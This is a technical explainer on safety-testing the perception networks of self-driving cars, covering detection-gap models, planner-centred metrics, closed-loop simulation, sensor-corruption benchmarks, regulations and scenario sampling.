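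The usual way to model duration is a Markov chain with two states, "detected" and "missed". If misses begin at a rate of λ per second and end at a rate of μ per second, then

share of time missed = λ / (λ + μ)

average length of a gap = 1 / μ

Suppose one detector has λ = 0.5 and μ = 4, and another has λ = 0.05 and μ = 0.4. Both miss the pedestrian 11 per cent of the time, so they would get the same score on a test that counts only the share of missed images. But the average gap is 0.25 s for the first detector and 2.5 s for the second. The chance that a gap lasts longer than 1.2 s is exp(−1.2μ), which is 0.8 per cent for the first and 62 per cent for the second.

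### Gaps, position errors and lost tracks

Piazzoni and colleagues tried this approach with Apollo 3.5, Baidu's open-source driving software, in the LGSVL simulator. They bypassed Apollo's perception and supplied object lists with hand-designed errors. They ran each experiment at least 30 times.

In the first set of tests, the car followed another vehicle to a red light while the error model randomly removed that vehicle from the car's detections. The share of runs without a collision rose with the detection rate up to about 75 per cent, then levelled off. The length of the gaps in detection had a much larger effect. Even with a low detection rate, the car could avoid a collision if each gap was short enough.

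In the second set, a pedestrian stood in the road or walked across it. Random position errors of up to 12 per cent of the distance and 1.5 degrees in direction made little difference to safety. The standing-pedestrian test can't show how much error is acceptable, because Apollo failed it even with perfect perception. The fault was in its planner, but without the runs with perfect perception, a tester would have blamed the detector.

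Losing the pedestrian's track was far more dangerous. In these runs the software detected the walking pedestrian in every frame but randomly treated them as a new object. As the probability of this approached 50 per cent, Apollo could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed, failed to predict their path and did not brake. The Uber software in Tempe failed in a similar way.

The tolerable error therefore depends on the scenario. A vehicle directly ahead is in the way however it has moved before, so the planner only needs to detect it occasionally. The planner also needs an unbroken track of someone who is about to walk into the lane. Piazzoni and colleagues simulated made-up errors instead of measured ones, so the 75 per cent figure isn't a pass mark for other cars. But the experiments show which properties of the errors a tester should measure.

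### Fitting the errors of real networks

In *Testing the Safety of Self-driving Vehicles by Simulating Perception and Prediction*, Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2020) examined how closely an error model has to imitate a real network by comparing five models of increasing complexity. They ran a real lidar network on recorded drives, gave its output to a planner, and noted which planned paths would hit something within three seconds. They then replaced the network's output with that of each error model and checked whether the same collisions appeared.

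The table uses their results for a planner trained on human driving. The number of false collisions follows from the recall and overlap they report.

| Error model | Real collisions reproduced, out of 100 | False collisions for every 100 real ones |
|---|---|---|
| None (perfect perception) | 58 | 10 |
| Gaussian noise and random misses | 93 | 169 |
| Mixture of Gaussians fitted to real errors | 94 | 271 |
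| Errors that depend on each object | 64 | 10 |
| Errors that depend on the whole scene | 74 | 14 |

Tests with perfect perception missed about four in ten of the collisions. Gaussian noise reproduced nearly all of them but also produced so many crashes the real network would not cause that an engineer would waste most of the time investigating them. The best model was a neural network that received a map, the positions of all road users and the areas hidden from the sensors.

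The comparison is somewhat unfair to the two Gaussian models. They draw errors at random, so they can have the right statistics and still put an error on the wrong car in a particular frame. That matters more for replaying a specific drive than for estimating how often the car crashes over thousands of drives. Even so, fitting a more complicated distribution to the errors did not help as long as the model did not account for where and when they happened.

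In *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation*, Sadeghi, Rogers and colleagues (2021) ran a car in a closed loop in the CARLA simulator. They trained a small neural network, called a surrogate, to predict which objects a lidar detector would find and where it would place them. The surrogate's inputs included distance and occlusion, which they estimated by tracing a coarse set of laser rays.

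In one scenario, the vehicle ahead swerved into the next lane and revealed a parked car. With perfect perception, the following car never used more than 9 per cent of its braking power. With the real detector, it braked late and at full power because the detector missed the parked car at first. The surrogate reproduced both the full braking and its timing. With a model that added Gaussian errors but never missed an object, the car used only 38 per cent of its braking power, so a tester relying on that model would have overlooked the emergency.

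They then compared a different lidar detector with its surrogate over a much larger set of urban and motorway drives:

| | Real detector | Surrogate | Perfect perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions with vehicles | 60 | 63 | 23 |
| Collisions with pedestrians | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Median time between collisions | 41 s | 63 s | 471 s |
| Average share of route completed | 82% | 94% | 91% |

The collision totals agree closely, although the planner was poor, with 23 collisions even under perfect perception. The surrogate's main weakness, visible in the last row, is that it cannot produce false alarms. The real detector sometimes mistook street furniture for an obstacle, which confused the planner. In the parked-car scenario, each simulated frame took about 0.09 s with the surrogate and 1.6 s with the real detector, which makes it practical to run roughly 20 times as many tests. Those timings come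 from a laptop processor, and the gain would be smaller if the detector ran on a graphics card.

*EMPERROR* (Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues, 2025) added the missing false alarms. Its model processes the true objects together with spare slots that can become false alarms. This lets it reproduce errors that involve several objects, such as a camera network reporting one vehicle twice at different distances. Random numbers control which errors appear, so the same scene can produce many different object lists.

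The researchers then searched those random numbers for errors that would make a planner hit something within three seconds. They kept each number within one, two or three standard deviations of its average so that the errors stayed plausible. For one of the three camera networks they imitated, the share of scenes with a planned collision rose from 3.4 per cent with typical errors to 4.5, 5.3 and 6.2 per cent at these three limits. The last rise is the 85 per cent increase in the paper's abstract. The errors that caused these collisions were generally no larger than the detector's ordinary mistakes.

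This is useful evidence that the size of an error is a poor guide to its danger. However, the researchers built a simple planner for the study, and it planned from recorded scenes without carrying out its plans. They also searched for the worst plausible case, so 6.2 per cent is not an estimate of how often the car would crash.

### When a better controller changes the pass mark

Simulation covers only the scenarios someone runs. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead derives a mathematical condition under which a car stays in control despite missed detections and measurement noise. It models the missed detections as a Markov chain and the noise as Gaussian.

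The idea is easiest to follow with a single error, such as the difference between the actual and the desired gap to the vehicle ahead. Suppose it shrinks at a rate s while the software detects that vehicle and grows at a rate g while it does not. For this simple case, their condition for the average squared error to stay bounded reduces to

λ / (λ + 2s) < 1 − 2g / μ

Take s = g = 1 per second, and let gaps last 0.25 s on average (μ = 4). If a miss begins every two seconds of normal detection (λ = 0.5), the left side is 0.2 and the right side 0.5, so the error stays bounded. If misses begin six times as often (λ = 3), the left side rises to 0.6 and the condition fails. The car still detects the vehicle 57 per cent of the time, so it spends more time correcting the error than making it worse. But the error grows so much during occasional long gaps that the average squared error has no limit.

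Yan and colleagues used the same two miss rates to test adaptive cruise control in simulation. At the low rate, their controller and three existing ones all kept the car stable. At the high rate, with the vehicle ahead constantly changing speed, only theirs did, and the simulations with the others included collisions. Because the same perception errors can be acceptable with one controller and dangerous with another, a pass mark for the network is valid only for the planner and controller assumed in deriving it. Engineers who change either one need to derive the pass mark again.

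The guarantee also assumes that the engineers know the miss rates and the noise level in advance, but both change with the weather. It doesn't cover a constant bias, such as one from a misaligned sensor. The cruise control example also assumes that the car keeps a rough estimate of the other vehicle's relative speed during a miss, but a real tracker may lose that estimate.

### Scoring a detector by its effect on the planner

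Running a simulator for every version of a network is slow, so a simple score is still useful for comparing detectors on recorded data. Planner-centred metrics provide such a score by measuring how much a detector's errors change the car's plan. The best-known is the planning KL-divergence (PKL), which Philion and colleagues introduced.

They trained a neural network to predict where a human driver would take the car over the next four seconds, given a map and the objects from the past two seconds. The network divides the road into squares 0.3 m wide and gives each a probability for every quarter of a second. The tester runs it with the true objects and again with the detected ones, then compares the two predictions. If p is the probability of a square with the true objects and q its probability with the detected ones, then

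PKL = sum over all times and squares of p × ln(p / q)

A perfect detector has a PKL of 0, and higher values are worse. For example, a planner that chooses only between stopping and driving on might give stopping a probability of 90 per cent when it receives the true objects. If the detector misses a pedestrian ahead and that probability falls to 10 per cent, the PKL is 1.76. If it misses a parked car behind and the probability falls only to 88 per cent, the PKL is 0.002. The metric therefore penalises the missed pedestrian more heavily without anyone having to rank the objects by importance.

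Philion and colleagues also picked scenes in which PKL and standard metrics disagreed about which detection errors were worse. People agreed with PKL 79 per cent of the time. This supports PKL as a measure of what looks dangerous, but it is weaker evidence than a link with actual collisions would be. *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) explains that the usual practice is to report the mean and median of PKL over all the samples in a dataset. A tester should also look at the highest values, because a single missed pedestrian barely changes the median.

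The main objection is that such a metric inherits the planner's faults. If the planner, like Uber's in Tempe, does not expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk, missing one who does might not change the plan, and the detector would then get a perfect score despite a fatal error. Philion and colleagues' planner is also imperfect. Its most probable position was on average 1.27 m from the true one, and it assumes that other road users don't react to the car.

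A second problem is that a large change of plan is not always dangerous. Li and Yang (2023) give two examples in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*. In one, a falsely detected traffic cone makes a car take a long but harmless detour. In the other, an error shifts the path only slightly, but into a real cone. PKL can rate the detour as worse, so Li and Yang propose measuring the change in the expected cost of each action instead.

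In Li and Yang's worked example, a car 2 m wide drives along a road 6 m wide with a cone near the left edge. Hitting the cone carries a penalty of 10 points, and braking hard carries a penalty of 5. The car will pass the cone, so driving on is better by 5 points. If the network places the cone in front of the car, driving on appears to carry a 10-point penalty, and braking appears better by 5. Li and Yang count only the part of the error that changes this comparison. However, their method needs a planner with an explicit list of penalties, and if those penalties are wrong, the score will be too.

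PKL also needs a planner that outputs probabilities. *Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving* (2022) avoids such measures because they assume randomness that a controller may not have. If a planner always outputs a single path, any change to that path makes the KL-divergence infinite, whether the path moves by a centimetre or into a wall.

A planner-centred metric is therefore better for ranking detectors than for approving one. Calculating it with two different planners would expose some of the faults that come from either planner. The tester can also rerun the worst-scoring scenes in a closed loop to see whether the car crashes.

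### Open-loop passes and closed-loop failures

In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) measured how often an open-loop test misses a failure that a closed-loop test would find. They tested three networks that steer a car directly from camera images, using 90 simulated scenarios with different roads, weather and traffic. A network passed the open-loop (offline) test if its average steering error was below 2.5 degrees. It passed the closed-loop (online) test if the car stayed within about 1 m of the centre of its lane.

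| Network | Passed both | Passed only open-loop | Passed only closed-loop | Failed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |

Of the 194 open-loop passes, 150 failed in the closed loop. In one scenario the steering error was below 1 degree in every image, but the small errors added up and the car drifted more than 1.5 m from the centre of the lane. Of the 76 open-loop failures, 74 also failed in the closed loop, and the two exceptions were borderline cases on short roads. The researchers looked for conditions, such as straight roads or dry weather, in which the open-loop result would be enough, but the best rule they found predicted agreement between the two tests correctly only 71 per cent of the time.

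These networks turn images directly into steering commands, so the percentages do not apply to a detector with a separate planner. A planner can correct for some errors, as Apollo did with jittery positions, so an open-loop test may be too strict. It can also be too lenient, because a recording does not show the consequences of late braking. A sensible procedure is to use open-loop tests, including scores on corrupted data, to reject weak networks with little effort, and to require a closed-loop test before accepting one.

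### What standards and regulators ask for

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system is not good enough for the situation. Manufacturers following it have to identify the limits of their sensors and perception software and the conditions that trigger them, then show that the remaining risk meets criteria they have justified. ISO/PAS 8800, a publicly available specification published in December 2024, takes a similar approach to AI in road vehicles. Engineers have to derive the AI component's requirements from the safety requirements of the whole vehicle and support them with evidence about the data and the tests. Neither document sets a minimum mAP or detection range.

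UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping and has been in force since 2021, requires systems that drive at up to 60 km/h to have a forward detection range of at least 46 m. That is enough distance to stop from 60 km/h by braking at a moderate 3.7 m/s² after a half-second delay. The system must also recognise conditions that shorten its range and compensate for them, for example by slowing down in fog.

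In January 2026, the UN working party on automated vehicles approved a draft of a broader regulation on automated driving systems and sent it to its parent body, WP.29, which had scheduled a vote for June. The draft relies on a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, and tests on tracks and roads, instead of one fixed detection range for every vehicle. Countries have about six months to object after a vote in favour, so the regulation could not take effect before early 2027. Manufacturers will still have to choose their own pass marks under it and justify them.

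## Applying sensor errors to recorded data

Once a pass mark is set, a tester can measure how much sensor error makes the network fail. The quickest way is to take recordings that people have already labelled, add a known error, called a corruption, to the sensor data, and run the network again. The road users and their true boxes stay the same, so any change in the score comes from the corruption.

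### From a recording to a result

1. Choose a labelled dataset that the network has not trained on. It needs raw data from every sensor the network uses, the classes and distances named in the pass mark, and whole sequences, so that the tracker can run too. The validation part of nuScenes, for example, has 150 scenes with about 6,000 labelled frames.
2. Run the unchanged network on the clean data and check that it reaches its published score. Then run the corruption software with the severity set to zero. If the score moves, the software is altering the data in some other way, for instance by compressing the images a second time.
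3. Choose corruptions from the list of errors, keeping those that can occur in the ODD.
4. Grade each corruption by a physical quantity, such as metres of visibility, degrees of yaw, milliseconds of delay or the number of failed lidar beams. For yaw, 0.5, 1 and 2 degrees would be sensible grades, since Narayanan, Sai and colleagues (2026), in *MambaFusion*, cite studies in which the calibration of deployed systems drifted by 0.5 to 2 degrees.
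5. Apply the corruption to every sensor it would affect on the road, and to no others. Fog affects the cameras and the lidar, whereas mud on a lens affects one camera.
6. Fix the random seeds, so that every network receives the same noise in the same frames. Repeat the test with a few other seeds to find out how much the result depends on chance.
7. Run the network without retraining it, and score it against the original boxes. Some evaluation tools ignore objects that have no lidar points. If the tester recounts the points after the corruption, the objects that the error hid drop out of the test and the score can rise.
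8. Report the results separately for each corruption, severity, class and distance.

A physical scale lets the tester give every sensor the same weather. A common definition of visibility is the distance V at which fog has cut contrast to 5 per cent. If a is the loss per metre, as in the earlier fog formula, then exp(−a × V) = 0.05, which gives

a ≈ 3 / V

Light from a pedestrian crosses the fog once on its way to the camera, but a laser pulse crosses it twice. The table shows how much light remains at 27 m, the distance at which the earlier pass mark requires a confirmed detection. It assumes that fog weakens the infrared laser about as much as visible light.

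| Visibility | Contrast left for the camera | Echo left for the lidar |
|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 67% | 44% |
| 100 m | 44% | 20% |
| 50 m | 20% | 4% |
| 20 m | 2% | 0.03% |

A common mistake is to add fog only to the camera images. At a visibility of 50 m, fog would reduce the lidar echo to 4 per cent of its full strength. If the recorded lidar data are left unchanged, a detector that fuses both sensors could score higher than it ever would on a foggy road.

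When a test includes several errors, the software should apply them in the order they occur. Fog reduces contrast before the light reaches the camera, and the camera's electronics add noise afterwards. Suppose a pedestrian differs from the background by 20 grey levels and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. Fog that leaves 20 per cent of the contrast reduces the difference to 4, which is less than the noise. If the tester adds the noise before the fog, the fog also reduces the noise to 1, and the pedestrian stands out as clearly as without fog.

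Splitting the results by class and distance leaves few objects in each group. If the network finds 80 per cent of 40 pedestrians, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 40), or about 6 percentage points. The error is larger if some of the 40 are the same person in successive frames. Repeating the test with more random seeds barely helps, because the pedestrians stay the same, so the tester has to add recordings or use wider distance bands.

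### Measuring the damage

The absolute score is simply the network's score on the corrupted data, such as its mAP. The other two measures compare it with the clean score:

share of clean score retained = corrupted score / clean score

relative corruption error = (clean score − corrupted score) / clean score

The second is 1 minus the first, so these two always agree with each other. They can disagree with the absolute score, as two invented detectors show:

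| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean mAP | 74 | 66 |
| Corrupted mAP | 50 | 48 |
| Share retained | 68% | 73% |
| Relative corruption error | 32% | 27% |

Detector B loses less, but detector A still performs better on the corrupted data. A detector that finds almost nothing in any weather could retain 100 per cent of its score. Whether a network passes should therefore depend on its absolute score, preferably recall at the car's own confidence threshold and at the required distance. The share retained is more useful for deciding what to repair, because it shows which errors do the most damage regardless of how well the network originally performed.

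Some benchmarks define "relative corruption error" as the points a network loses divided by the points a reference network loses. With B as the reference, A scores 24 / 18, or 1.33. The score depends on the reference, so testers should check the definition before comparing results from different papers.

### What the benchmarks corrupt

Testers can use existing corruptions instead of writing every one themselves. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) provided 15 corruptions of camera images, each at five severities, grouped into noise, blur, weather and digital effects. It also prohibited training networks on these corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how a network handles errors that are new to it. *Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors* (2022) extended the approach to lidar-based detectors.

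KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C cover cameras and lidar together. *Robustness-Aware 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2024), a review, describes how their developers applied a set of 27 corruptions to three existing datasets. The corruptions fall into five groups:

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Weather (4) | Snow, rain, fog, strong sunlight |
| Sensor (10) | Thinned-out lidar points, missing patches, crosstalk, lost field of view; three kinds of random noise for each of the two sensors |
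| Motion (3) | Wrong correction for the car's own motion, moving objects, motion blur |
| Object (8) | Five kinds of lidar noise or loss on single objects; objects skewed, rescaled or turned |
| Alignment (2) | Camera and lidar misaligned in space or in time |

Skewing, rescaling or rotating an object changes the scene rather than the sensor's measurement of it, so tests of sensor error should leave these three changes out of any averaged results.

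The severities are harder to interpret. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that they are only levels from 1 to 5, not tied to physical quantities such as snowfall or visibility. Snow at level 3 and fog at level 3 are therefore not equally severe in any useful sense. The paper's KITTI-C scores cover only cars, so they cannot show whether a detector still finds pedestrians.

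Other benchmarks each focus on one type of system. Robo3D tests networks that use only lidar, and RoboBEV tests networks that build a bird's-eye view from cameras alone. *MultiCorrupt* (2024) tests detectors that fuse lidar and camera data. Its software applies corruptions, including adverse weather, to the nuScenes recordings at several levels of severity.

### A failure that an average hides

Most benchmarks average the score over all severities, which can hide the score at the severity that matters. Hsiang and Chen (2024), in *Development of an Effective Corruption-Related Scenario-Based Testing Approach for Robustness Verification*, graded fog by visibility instead. They simulated camera images of city and motorway traffic and tested Faster R-CNN, a standard image detector, after training it on clear images only. The table gives its average precision in per cent, with boxes matched at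 an IoU of 0.5.

| Visibility | City | Motorway |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 78 | 93 |
| 200 m | 76 | 88 |
| 140 m | 70 | 82 |
| 80 m | 57 | 70 |
| 50 m | 44 | 59 |
| 20 m | 7 | 39 |

The city score averaged over the seven fog levels is 56, or 71 per cent of the clear-weather score. At a visibility of 20 m, the detector retained only 9 per cent of its clear-weather score. Adding more levels of light fog would raise the average without improving the detector.

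Testers should report the score at the worst severity inside the operational design domain (ODD) alongside the average, and test more severity levels where the score falls fastest. Here the city score fell by 37 points between 50 m and 20 m, so a car that has to detect pedestrians at 27 m needs closer testing in that range.

The same experiments show why it is a mistake to compare unequal severities. The city score was 56 with the highest level of faulty pixels, at which 15 per cent of the camera's pixels were faulty, in clusters of 2 by 2. The score was 7 in the thickest fog. The thickest fog in the test did more harm than the highest level of faulty pixels, but fog is not necessarily the more dangerous of the two. Dense fog does occur on roads, whereas a camera with 15 per cent of its pixels faulty would probably be repaired immediately. One way to make severities comparable is to choose,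 for each error, the level that cars exceed in the same share of driving time, such as one hour in a thousand.

### Cameras, lidar and both together

Song and colleagues' paper includes nuScenes-C scores for networks from 2021 and 2022 that had not been hardened against corruption. BEVFormer uses only cameras, CenterPoint uses only lidar, and TransFusion uses both. The scores are mAP averaged over the five levels, with the share of the clean score in brackets. The shares for TransFusion are approximate because its clean score comes from a separate comparison in the paper.

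| Corruption | BEVFormer | CenterPoint | TransFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.7 | 59.3 | 67.5 |
| Snow | 5.7 (14%) | 55.9 (94%) | 63.3 (94%) |
| Rain | 25.0 (60%) | 56.1 (95%) | 65.4 (97%) |
| Fog | 32.8 (79%) | 43.8 (74%) | 53.7 (80%) |
| Strong sunlight | 41.7 (100%) | 54.2 (91%) | 55.1 (82%) |

TransFusion, the fused detector, has the highest score in every row. It leads the lidar detector by 8 to 10 points in clear weather, rain and fog, but by less than 1 point in strong sunlight. It loses a larger share of its score in sunlight than either of the other two detectors, which would be hard to predict from the single-sensor tests. The sunlight row is also a real example of the measures disagreeing, because BEVFormer retains all of its clear-weather score but still scores by far the lowest.

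BEVFormer's unchanged score is suspicious, because NHTSA lists glare among the conditions in which Tesla's camera-only system crashed. The simulated sun may have covered too few objects. When a corruption has no effect, the tester should look at the corrupted images before concluding that the network is robust.

Fusion did not protect every network from bad weather. TransFusion had only small losses in rain and snow, but Song and colleagues report much larger ones on KITTI-C for another fused detector, Focals Conv. Its average precision for cars was about 82 per cent on KITTI's clean test set and 81 per cent in strong sunlight, but fell to 45 per cent in fog, 41 in rain and 35 in snow.

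The effect of a sensor fault depended heavily on the pattern of the error. CenterPoint retained 99 per cent of its score when the lidar points were thinned out, 35 per cent when the lidar lost part of its field of view, and only 19 per cent when the correction for the car's own motion was wrong. Detectors on nuScenes usually merge several lidar rotations to get more points on each object, and a motion error puts the older points in the wrong place. The motion-error result agrees with Matos's closed-loop tests, in which gyroscope faults were among the most dangerous. Random noise was the worst sensor fault for the camera detector, which retained a third of its score under two of the three kinds of noise.

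Song and colleagues also built a model to resist such errors, and it scores higher. However, they pretrained it on the same 27 corruptions, so its results do not show how it would handle errors it was not trained on.

### Two errors at once

Rain, darkness and a dirty lens often occur together, but testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Testing 27 corruptions separately at five severity levels requires running the network on 135 corrupted copies of the nuScenes validation data. This takes about 21 hours at 10.8 frames a second, the speed Song and colleagues give for their fused baseline. The 27 corruptions form 351 pairs, each with 25 combinations of severity, and testing them all would take eight weeks.

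Hsiang and Chen shorten the list before forming pairs. They train a copy of the detector on each corruption and measure how far training on one error also helps against another. Here "gain" means the rise in the share of the clean score retained, compared with a detector trained only on clean images. The overlap between corruptions 1 and 2 is the average of two ratios, or zero if that average is negative:

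- the gain on 2 from training on 1, divided by the gain on 2 from training on 2
- the gain on 1 from training on 2, divided by the gain on 1 from training on 1.

Suppose training on rain raises the share retained in rain by 30 points, and training on fog raises that same share by 24 points. The first ratio is 24/30, or 0.8. If the second ratio, measured in fog, is 0.6, the overlap is 0.7.

The filter keeps the corruption that overlaps with the most others and deletes the ones it can represent. It repeats this until every remaining overlap is below a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 0.4, the filter reduced nine corruptions to three, both in the city and on the motorway. Fog represented rain, 2-by-2 clusters of faulty pixels represented five other pixel faults, and raindrops on the windscreen stayed because no other corruption could represent them. When Hsiang and Chen weighted each of the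 three by the size of its group, the scores came within 1 point of those on the full set.

That comparison used only detectors already trained on corrupted images, so the short list might be less accurate for detectors trained without them. Fog may represent rain so well because the simulated rain included reduced visibility. The method also needs a separate training run for each corruption, which is worthwhile only if the tester will reuse the short list many times.

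They then tested pairs made from the three remaining corruptions. The detector trained on clear city images had an average score of 68 on single corruptions and 41 on pairs. On the motorway, the score fell from 83 to 61. All four averages include some clean images.

Part of this drop occurs because the pairs used only severe levels, such as fog with a visibility of 42.5 or 27.5 m, while the single corruptions covered the full range. Interpolating the single-corruption results to the severities used in the pairs gives scores of about 57 for the city and 75 for the motorway. Combining the errors therefore accounts for about 16 of the 27 points lost in the city and 14 of the 21 lost on the motorway.

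The interpolated figures can also be used to predict the combined effect of two errors. In the city, the detector keeps about 32 per cent of its clean score with fog at these severities and 76 per cent with the faulty pixels. If the two effects multiply, it keeps 0.32 × 0.76, or about 24 per cent, with both. The same calculation for all three pairs predicts average scores of 42 for the city and 61 for the motorway, and Hsiang and Chen measured 41 and 61. These results come from one camera detector in one simulator, and an average over three pairs could hide a pair that doesn't fit the prediction. The product is still a useful first guess, and a tester can try a few pairs and investigate any that score well below it.

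Multiplying the effects of separate errors gives a poor estimate of their combined effect when one sensor can make up for the loss of another. Suppose a fused detector retains 90 per cent of its score without its cameras and 60 per cent without its lidar. The product is 54 per cent, but the detector finds nothing when both sensors are lost. Errors that can disable two sensors together, such as fog or a power fault, need their own test.

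### A stop sign in fog and rain

A pass mark based on stopping distance needs results broken down by distance, which mAP does not provide. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US standards institute NIST, shows how to obtain them. The study used simulated images from CARLA instead of corrupted recordings, but otherwise followed much the same procedure.

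A simulated car approached a stop sign at 48 km/h. Five standard camera detectors processed each image, and the researchers averaged the detectors' confidence that the sign was there. The average had to reach 0.75 before the car was 25.55 m from the sign, the car's stopping distance on a dry road, and then stay above 0.75.

The first set of 972 test scenarios combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun direction and sun height with four degrees of obstruction, from a clear view to a badly obscured sign. Another 1,056 scenarios covered wider ranges of weather and more kinds of obstruction. A large share of the scenarios passed. Fog and a low sun harmed detection the most, and a partly hidden sign delayed it further.

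In one clear-weather scenario, a parked ambulance hid part of the sign. The average confidence was close to zero at the stopping distance and passed 0.75 only within 13.55 m of the sign. The car travels about 13 m while reacting, so it would have started braking less than a metre before the sign. On a rainy night with the same ambulance, the confidence rose to 0.68 at 16.55 m, dropped to 0.55 three metres later and then recovered. A test that recorded only the first detection would have missed that drop.

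The researchers also drove a real car at 40 km/h towards a stop sign partly hidden by a person standing in front of it. None of the five detectors found the sign until the car was inside its stopping distance of 19 m. The two real drives, one at this speed and one at 16 km/h, show that such failures happen outside the simulator, but two drives are too few to show how often.

The absolute figures have limited value for other cars. The study covers one type of object, and an average over five detectors can differ from any single detector's output. Some of the altered signs were deliberate attacks rather than natural errors. The simulator's fog setting is a percentage with no corresponding visibility value, so readers cannot compare it with Hsiang and Chen's fog.

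The rain tests were also too easy to pass because Vassilev and colleagues used the dry-road stopping distance in all their simulations. Their own formula gives about 51 m on wet asphalt with a one-second reaction time, so a detector could pass in heavy rain and still detect the sign 25 m too late.

Testing every combination also limited how finely the first set could vary the weather. Using five levels of each weather setting instead of three would have increased the number of scenarios from 972 to 12,500, all with the same road, speed and stop sign.

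## Generating varied scenarios

Corrupting a recording changes the sensor data but not the scene. Adding fog does not put a pedestrian behind a parked van or turn a straight road into a bend. Recordings also contain few rare combinations of conditions. Suppose 10 per cent of driving minutes are rainy, 20 per cent are at night, one in 1,000 includes a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle, and one in 1,000 has a failed lidar beam. If these are independent, all four coincide in one minute out of 50 million, or about once in 95 years of non-stop driving.

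A scenario generator can produce that minute on demand. It can also repeat a scene with only one thing changed, which helps testers find the cause of a failure. *Scenic* (2018) describes a programming language for this work. The tester writes a short program that describes a range of scenes and how likely each one is. The software samples scenes from that range, and a simulator turns them into images for the network. In *Scenic* (2020), a later account of the language, the researchers took one image that a car detector had failed on and wrote scenarios that varied a few features while keeping most of the scene fixed. After three rounds, they found that the car's model, its closeness to the camera and the viewing angle all contributed to the failure.

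Conventional simulators also supply exact labels, because the software places every object. The labels include even pedestrians completely hidden behind a van, so the tester has to set a minimum visibility below which a missed object doesn't count, and apply the same limit to real recordings.

### Turning the ODD into a parameter space

A parameter space lists everything that may vary, with a range or a set of values for each item. The ODD, once expressed in numbers, sets the outer limits. Starting from a standard scheme helps avoid leaving out a whole category. *1001 Ways of Scenario Generation for Testing of Self-driving Cars* (Schütt, Ransiek and colleagues, 2023) describes a scheme with six layers: the road, traffic infrastructure such as signs, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving objects, the environment, and digital information such as radio networks.

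The six layers do not include the state of the car's own sensors, so a tester who follows the scheme literally will generate varied traffic but observe all of it with perfect sensors. The Japanese car makers' association, JAMA, does cover sensing problems in its *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver2.0*, which has a chapter on perception disturbances alongside the one on traffic disturbances. *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (2020) notes that a change in sensor design, such as a different camera lens or lidar sampling rate, can also reduce a network's accuracy.

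A small parameter space for a car that drives in cities might look like this:

| Group | Factor | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Road | Shape | Straight, bend, crossroads, crest |
| Traffic | Car's speed | 20, 30, 40, 50 km/h |
| Traffic | Pedestrian's movement | Standing, crossing from left, crossing from right, walking along the road |
| Traffic | Pedestrian's clothing | Dark, white, patterned, reflective |
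| Traffic | Share of the body hidden | 0, 25, 50, 75% |
| Environment | Light | Noon, low sun ahead, dusk, night |
| Environment | Rain | 0, 2, 5, 10 mm/h |
| Sensors | Camera lens | Clean, wet, 5% muddy, 15% muddy |
| Sensors | Yaw error between camera and lidar | 0, 0.5, 1, 2 degrees |
| Sensors | Failed lidar beams | 0, 1, 4, 8 of 32 |

Traffic data can help set the ranges. JAMA's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* uses recorded traffic to define a "reasonably foreseeable" range for manoeuvres such as another vehicle cutting in. The tester also has to record which factors depend on each other. For example, if the software chooses the sun's height and direction separately, some scenes will have a midday sun in the northern sky over a European city. Calculating both from the place, date and time avoids this.

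### Grid, random and quasi-random sampling

The simplest way to cover the space of scenarios is a grid, which tests every combination of chosen values. Testing ten values for each of two factors takes 100 tests, but with ten factors, even two values each require 1,024. A grid also wastes tests when some factors have no effect. If only the pedestrian's distance matters, a 10-by-10 grid covers just ten distances in 100 tests, whereas 100 random tests would cover 100 different distances.

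A finer grid does not always solve the problem. *The Inadequacy of Discrete Scenarios in Assessing Deep Neural Networks* (Mori, Liang and colleagues, 2022) examines how well a tester can predict a perception network's results by checking it at grid points and interpolating between them. According to Schütt and colleagues' summary, a finer grid improved the predictions only up to a point. After that, the error rate stopped falling because the network's results contained isolated outliers and fluctuations that the grid points missed. A network that passes at 40 km/h and 42 km/h may therefore still fail at 41 km/h.

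Random sampling avoids fixed grid points and lets the tester add tests at any time. If the simulation is realistic and the draws follow the frequencies of real traffic, the share of failures estimates how often the network would fail on the road. However, random points leave gaps by chance. If failures occupy 1 per cent of the space, 100 random tests miss all of them with a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

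Quasi-random sampling uses a fixed sequence of points designed to fill the gaps. One of the best known is the Halton sequence. To find the value of the first factor in test n, write n in base 2 and reverse its digits after the point. For the second factor, do the same in base 3. For example, 4 is 100 in base 2, which becomes 0.001, or 1/8. In base 3 it is 11, which becomes 0.11, or 4/9. If the pedestrian's speed ranges from 2 to 10 m/s and the car's distance when they step out from 30 to 60 m, the first four tests are:

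| Test | Position in speed range | Speed | Position in distance range | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 6 m/s | 1/3 | 40 m |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4 m/s | 2/3 | 50 m |
| 3 | 3/4 | 8 m/s | 1/9 | 33 m |
| 4 | 1/8 | 3 m/s | 4/9 | 43 m |

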